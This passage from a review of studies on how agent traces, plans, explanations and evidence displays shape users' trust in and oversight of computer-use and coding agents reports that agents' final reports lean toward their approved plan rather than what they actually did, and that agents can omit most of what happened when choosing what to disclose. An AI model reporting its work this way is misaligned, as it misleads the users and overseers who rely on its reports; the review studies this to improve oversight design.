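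The participants in the two studies had different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the poor one for Microsoft's flowchart. Yan and colleagues asked about the session itself, such as where an error had occurred or what had caused it, so participants knew what to look for. A good diagram should likewise help a teacher who already wonders where Dana's 71 came from. Participants in the Microsoft study had to judge whether a plausible answer was wrong, with no sign of where the error might be.

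Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied that harder situation in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the task's automatic checks. They told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had been lazy, since in 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required. What mattered was the kind of check:

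- In 23 cases, people did only something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 40 cases, they tested a risk that came from the requirements, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect.
- In 5 of those 35 cases, they had the evidence in front of them and didn't recognise it.

In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not. A display that ticks "handles refunds" gives the user nothing to test, but one that proposes the refund test and shows the result would let them see the error. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems show untested requirements and help users build tests like this one, but they haven't tried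 it.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how well they had done, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They interpreted the evidence better afterward, but they didn't check more often. Success rates also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Any comparison of displays that uses eight or nine tasks, as Microsoft's and HANSEL's did, could easily come out differently with a different set of tasks.

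### Original text or an explanation

The largest of these experiments tested a choice that every designer of a trace has to make, what to show people who are checking an AI's work, although it didn't involve an agent. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

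| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Correct judgments | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |

The small differences in the second row were not significant. But that row and the acceptance rates together imply that people caught roughly 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 41% with the explanation. The explanation group made up for this by accepting nearly all the right answers, so a study that reports only overall accuracy could miss that the explanation made people worse at catching mistakes.

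Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, which made its explanations more one-sided than they needed to be. But a computer-use agent is also justifying what it has just done when it states its reasons. Other fact-checking experiments mostly found similar results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people only the evidence improved their judgments when the AI was right (79% correct, compared with 62% without help) and did not worsen them when it was wrong. No other form of help did both. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations did not necessarily make people accept wrong answers if the evidence was in the same window. About two-thirds of its participants opened every document, probably because each was only a click away and the explanations referred to them directly.

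## Do these displays lead people to trust an agent to the right degree?

A display can make a user more confident in an agent without improving the agent's work. Microsoft's linked interface raised confidence even among people who had just accepted a wrong answer. With Sidekick, people left fewer errors in the spreadsheet, but their ratings of trust didn't change. People's feelings about an agent and what they do with its work can evidently change independently, a distinction researchers on industrial automation made long before language models.

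### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person who trusts an agent expects it to help them reach their goals when the result is uncertain and they have something to lose. The teacher trusts the agent if they believe the column of scores is right, and relies on it if they submit the column unchecked.

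How much people rely on automation depends on their trust in it, but also on their workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of using it. A teacher with ten minutes until the deadline may submit the agent's scores despite doubting them. Another may trust the agent completely and still type in three scores by hand because instructing it would take longer.

Lee and See describe two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when that isn't warranted. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust," since more trust would have helped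 in the paper mills but the ship's crew already had too much.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. It should also change when the automation's ability changes, and apply to particular functions rather than the whole system. Suppose an agent reads typed scores almost perfectly and handwritten ones badly. A teacher who trusts it moderately with everything may be about right on average, but will waste time checking typed scores and accept too many handwritten ones unchecked.

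Lee and See reviewed evidence that pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, and that photographs can make a website seem more credible. Similarly, a trace that shows a sharp screenshot beside an agent's statement might lead the teacher to believe the statement before comparing the two.

### Counting accepted and rejected outputs

To find out whether a display works, researchers have to count users' decisions. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts these decisions by whether the automation was right and whether the person accepted its output. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, an agent copies 100 scores and gets 80 right, and the teacher checks them with one of two displays.

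| | Plain display | Polished display |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Right scores accepted (proper use) | 74 | 78 |
| Right scores rejected (disuse) | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong scores accepted (misuse) | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong scores rejected (proper disuse) | 14 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 88 | 82 |

The teacher trusts the agent more with the polished display than with the plain one and accepts 14 more scores, ten of them wrong. With the plain display, the teacher accepts 92.5% of the right scores and 30% of the wrong ones, a gap of 62.5 percentage points. With the polished display, the gap is only 17.5 points, so the teacher's acceptance is a weak sign that a score is right.

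The total in the last row can also be misleading, especially as agents improve. If the agent got 98 scores right, a teacher who accepted every score would make 98 correct decisions and catch no errors.

Chen and colleagues also list a case missing from the table, in which the person overrides a wrong output but replaces it with another mistake. Something like this happened to the three people in Microsoft's study who noticed the invented aquarium price but still didn't reach the right total.

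Trust ratings can't replace these counts. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research still uses one overall rating, although calibration depends on how trust compares with the system's ability in each situation. The effect of trust also depends on its source. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* cites an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm, in which trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on transparency increased the number of correct rejections.

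### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what an agent should show its operator. They adapted it from research on situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Their model has three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers why: its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account.
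- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen: the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the forecast.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes a simulator display in which a battery icon stood for the agent's status, a clock icon meant that the agent was giving priority to time, and a red box beside the clock meant that it expected to lose time.

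An operator doesn't always need every level of transparency. In an emergency, the proposed action and its expected result may be enough. Chen and colleagues also didn't expect transparency to raise trust. A good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less.

The displays for computer-use agents fit this model unevenly:

| Display | Closest level | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts, hidden windows | 2, as a constraint | Poor: they show what the agent may use, which may play no part in its reasoning |
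| Outlines, screenshot logs | 1, as part of the agent's state | Poor: the model has no separate place for what the agent received |
| Second cursors, live views | 1 | Good |
| Stated reasons | 2 | Poor: the text may differ from what caused the action |
| Evidence links | 2 | Partial: they show support for a statement, not the cause of an action |
| Plans, highlights on the next click | 1 and part of 3 | Partial: they show the next step but not its likely result |

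Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest basing displays on the stages in which the agent processes information, which leaves more room for observations. For a system that prevents collisions at sea, the screen could box and label the objects the system has detected, mark the collision risks and then offer possible routes. On a desktop, the equivalent of the first stage is the screenshot the model received.

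Level 2 depends on a designer being able to put the agent's reasoning on the screen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that theories of trust in automation were based on the assumption that someone designed the information operators saw, whereas an AI agent writes its own plan, commentary and final report. In 2,327 coding sessions, they compared the types of action in each report with those in the plan and in the log. The more the agent had departed from the plan, the more its report leaned towards the plan rather than the log, although reports overall were no closer to the plan than to the log. A user who approved a plan could therefore get the most misleading report when the agent had strayed furthest from it.

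Hardly any display reaches Level 3. Apple's prompt that counts the e-mails a program could reach comes close, because it shows how large a consequence could be. For the teacher, a Level 3 display might warn that the agent is about to overwrite 30 cells and misreads about one handwritten score in ten. The error rate shouldn't come from the agent's own estimate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that agents' confidence estimates can still be badly calibrated, and proposes testing whether users do better with reliability figures from measured performance.

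### Evidence from drones, vehicles and control rooms

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments, published between 2000 and January 2021, that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Of 1,575 papers, 17 met their criteria. About half concerned the military, and others dealt with self-driving cars, aviation and nuclear power. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the results depended on what people had to do:

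| Task | Studies | Direction of results |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the agent's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, no change in workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Moderately better awareness and performance, usually with no extra workload |
| Only monitor the agent | 6 | Unclear |

Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, and they found either an improvement or no effect. Only two found that transparency increased workload. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The studies differed too much in their measures and statistics for the reviewers to calculate a combined effect.

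The review didn't include trust as an outcome, so it can't show whether people trusted the automation to the right degree. It does have evidence on whether people accept and reject advice correctly, which is closer to what a designer needs. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* agrees that transparency usually helps with this, but cites other experiments that found no benefit and one in which people became biased towards agreeing with the automation.

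The most encouraging results came from the task in which an operator judged a proposal, which is much like checking a finished spreadsheet. Twelve of the 17 studies also used students or other non-experts, so their participants were more like desktop users than you might expect from the military settings.

In several experiments, people compared plans for unmanned vehicles by criteria such as speed, coverage and fuel. They knew what a good plan looked like, and the display gave them the relevant quantities. Somebody who asks a desktop agent for the cheapest museum membership has no such set of criteria and figures, and the agent's explanation may be invented. Desktop users also have less training and more freedom to look away. They do have the advantage that they can usually take their time. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* reports that too much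 information can worsen performance in driving because people need time to process it.

In one set of experiments, licensed nuclear operators did better when information about automatic equipment appeared beside the components on their normal displays. Another experiment may be the closest parallel to a desktop agent. In it, an agent started up a whole simulated plant and reported its activities on separate screens. The extra screens didn't improve the operators' awareness, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the process. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the screens drew attention away from the plant, or that operators couldn't watch both. A long trace in a side panel could likewise distract a user who should be looking at the spreadsheet.

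### Helping to plan did not help people judge the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent more accurately when they take part in its work. After exclusions, the analysis covered 248 of the 347 people recruited online. One group could edit the agent's plan, a second could correct each action as it came up, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and called simulated services instead of operating a computer screen.

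Each person worked through six tasks, three of which began with a flawed plan. After the planning stage, they said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues scored the answer 1 if the person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating, and 0 otherwise.

The group that could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions scored 0.51 on average, and the other three groups each averaged 0.50. Anyone who trusted all six original plans would also have scored 0.50. Editing the plan did not significantly change these scores, and correcting the actions did not significantly change the scores for trust in the final result, which averaged about 0.65 in all four groups.

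| Task | Original plan | Trust score for the plan, range over the four groups | Correct result with no user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 0.11–0.21 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 0.03–0.10 | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 0.80–0.97 | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 0.82–0.90 | 98% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 0.75–0.85 | 6% |

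The last column shows a weakness in the measure. People scored 0 for trusting the credit card plan, although it usually worked, and 1 for trusting the trip plan, although the agent nearly always went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. With no involvement, 89% of people trusted its plan, which never worked because it put two transactions into one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step.

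Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But only about one in ten of them got the currency task right, and on average, editing made correct plans slightly worse. In the alarm task, editing plans significantly reduced the share of correct results. Correcting the agent's actions helped more, most clearly in the trip task, where success rose from 6% to 23% because some people noticed the wrong itinerary.

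He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they looked sensible, with a clear structure and steps that covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." The experiment didn't compare tidy plans with untidy ones, so it didn't test this explanation. Another likely cause is that people couldn't see which action each step would turn into, so only someone who remembered the rule about one action per step could see the flaw in the currency plan. He and colleagues propose showing the predicted action beside each step while the user can still edit it.

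This makes plans look less promising as a place to show an agent's access. Users of Claude Code reject far more plans than individual permission requests, but nobody has shown that the plans they reject are the bad ones. Taking part also raised people's mental workload and lowered their confidence. Lower confidence would help if it applied only to bad plans, but their trust was no better matched to plan quality. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current agents would avoid many of these errors, but the remaining ones may be just as hard to spot in a well-written plan.

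### How much should an agent disclose?

In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at a large technology company what transparency should mean. All had built systems in which several AI agents work together. Their mix of jobs matches that of the 13 Microsoft employees in the earlier study of mental models, so the two papers may draw on the same interviews.

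Some participants wanted to see nearly everything. One developer wanted to always know what information an agent had when it made a decision, because "that's where some corruption could happen". People working under compliance rules needed to trace which data an agent had used. Another participant complained that products list everything they can do but almost never what they can't.

The arguments for disclosing less mostly concerned ordinary users. One participant thought developers need the details to isolate a bug, while users need a clear account of how the system works and its strengths and weaknesses. Another said it was too early for broad transparency towards users. A non-developer in He and colleagues' experiment found the plans "far, far too detailed" and only wanted the job done.

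One participant described the catch-22 in the title. Businesses need transparency before they can rely on these systems long term, but new customers first want proof that the systems work. They ask for transparency later, often after something has gone wrong, when it may be too late to record what the agent saw. An interface can keep a full record from the first step while showing very little of it, though this somewhat reduces privacy.

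Naik and colleagues interviewed builders, who were often guessing what users want, and did not measure whether any display changed how much users relied on an agent. Several participants also valued transparency because it builds trust, which is a different goal from helping people reject bad work. The argument for selective disclosure is strongest when users have little attention to give, as is usually the case, but somebody has to choose what to leave out. If the agent chooses, it can leave out most of what happened. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model reconstruct coding sessions from the agents' final reports alone, it recovered about a fifth of the log. Fixed rules or a separate checker would be a safer way to choose what the user sees first.

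### Detail on request

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that starts with a summary and lets users open the details. The interface answers questions about research papers and splits each answer into claims. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims in the papers the answer includes. Users can click a claim to see the matching claim and evidence from a paper, and red cards list relevant claims that the answer omitted. Similar cards could show the sources an agent left unopened, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues want agents' traces to list.

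Compared with a simpler display that linked sentences to source passages, PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the answers but did not significantly change how much they relied on them. People may not have time to read the evidence they are shown, and those who doubt an answer may have no easier way to get the work done.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make the user think before accepting the result. He and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reports that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance when people make decisions with AI advice. The spreadsheet could hide a few of the agent's scores until the teacher has read them from the PDF, so that the teacher forms a judgment without seeing the agent's answer.

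Random checks of this kind would miss a lot. If two of 30 scores are wrong and the teacher checks five at random, the chance of including at least one wrong score is

1 − (25 × 24) / (30 × 29) ≈ 0.31

Checking every score would catch more errors but save no work, and users would soon click through a prompt on every row out of habit. The interface could instead ask users to check only the rows that show signs of trouble, such as a blurred digit or two different scores for the same student.

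The interface could also respond to the teacher's behaviour. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* found that most research tries to prevent over-trust by displaying information all the time, and that very few studies try to detect it as it happens. An interface that detected over-trust would interrupt a teacher who accepts 30 scores in two seconds, but not one who has just opened the PDF to check Dana's row.
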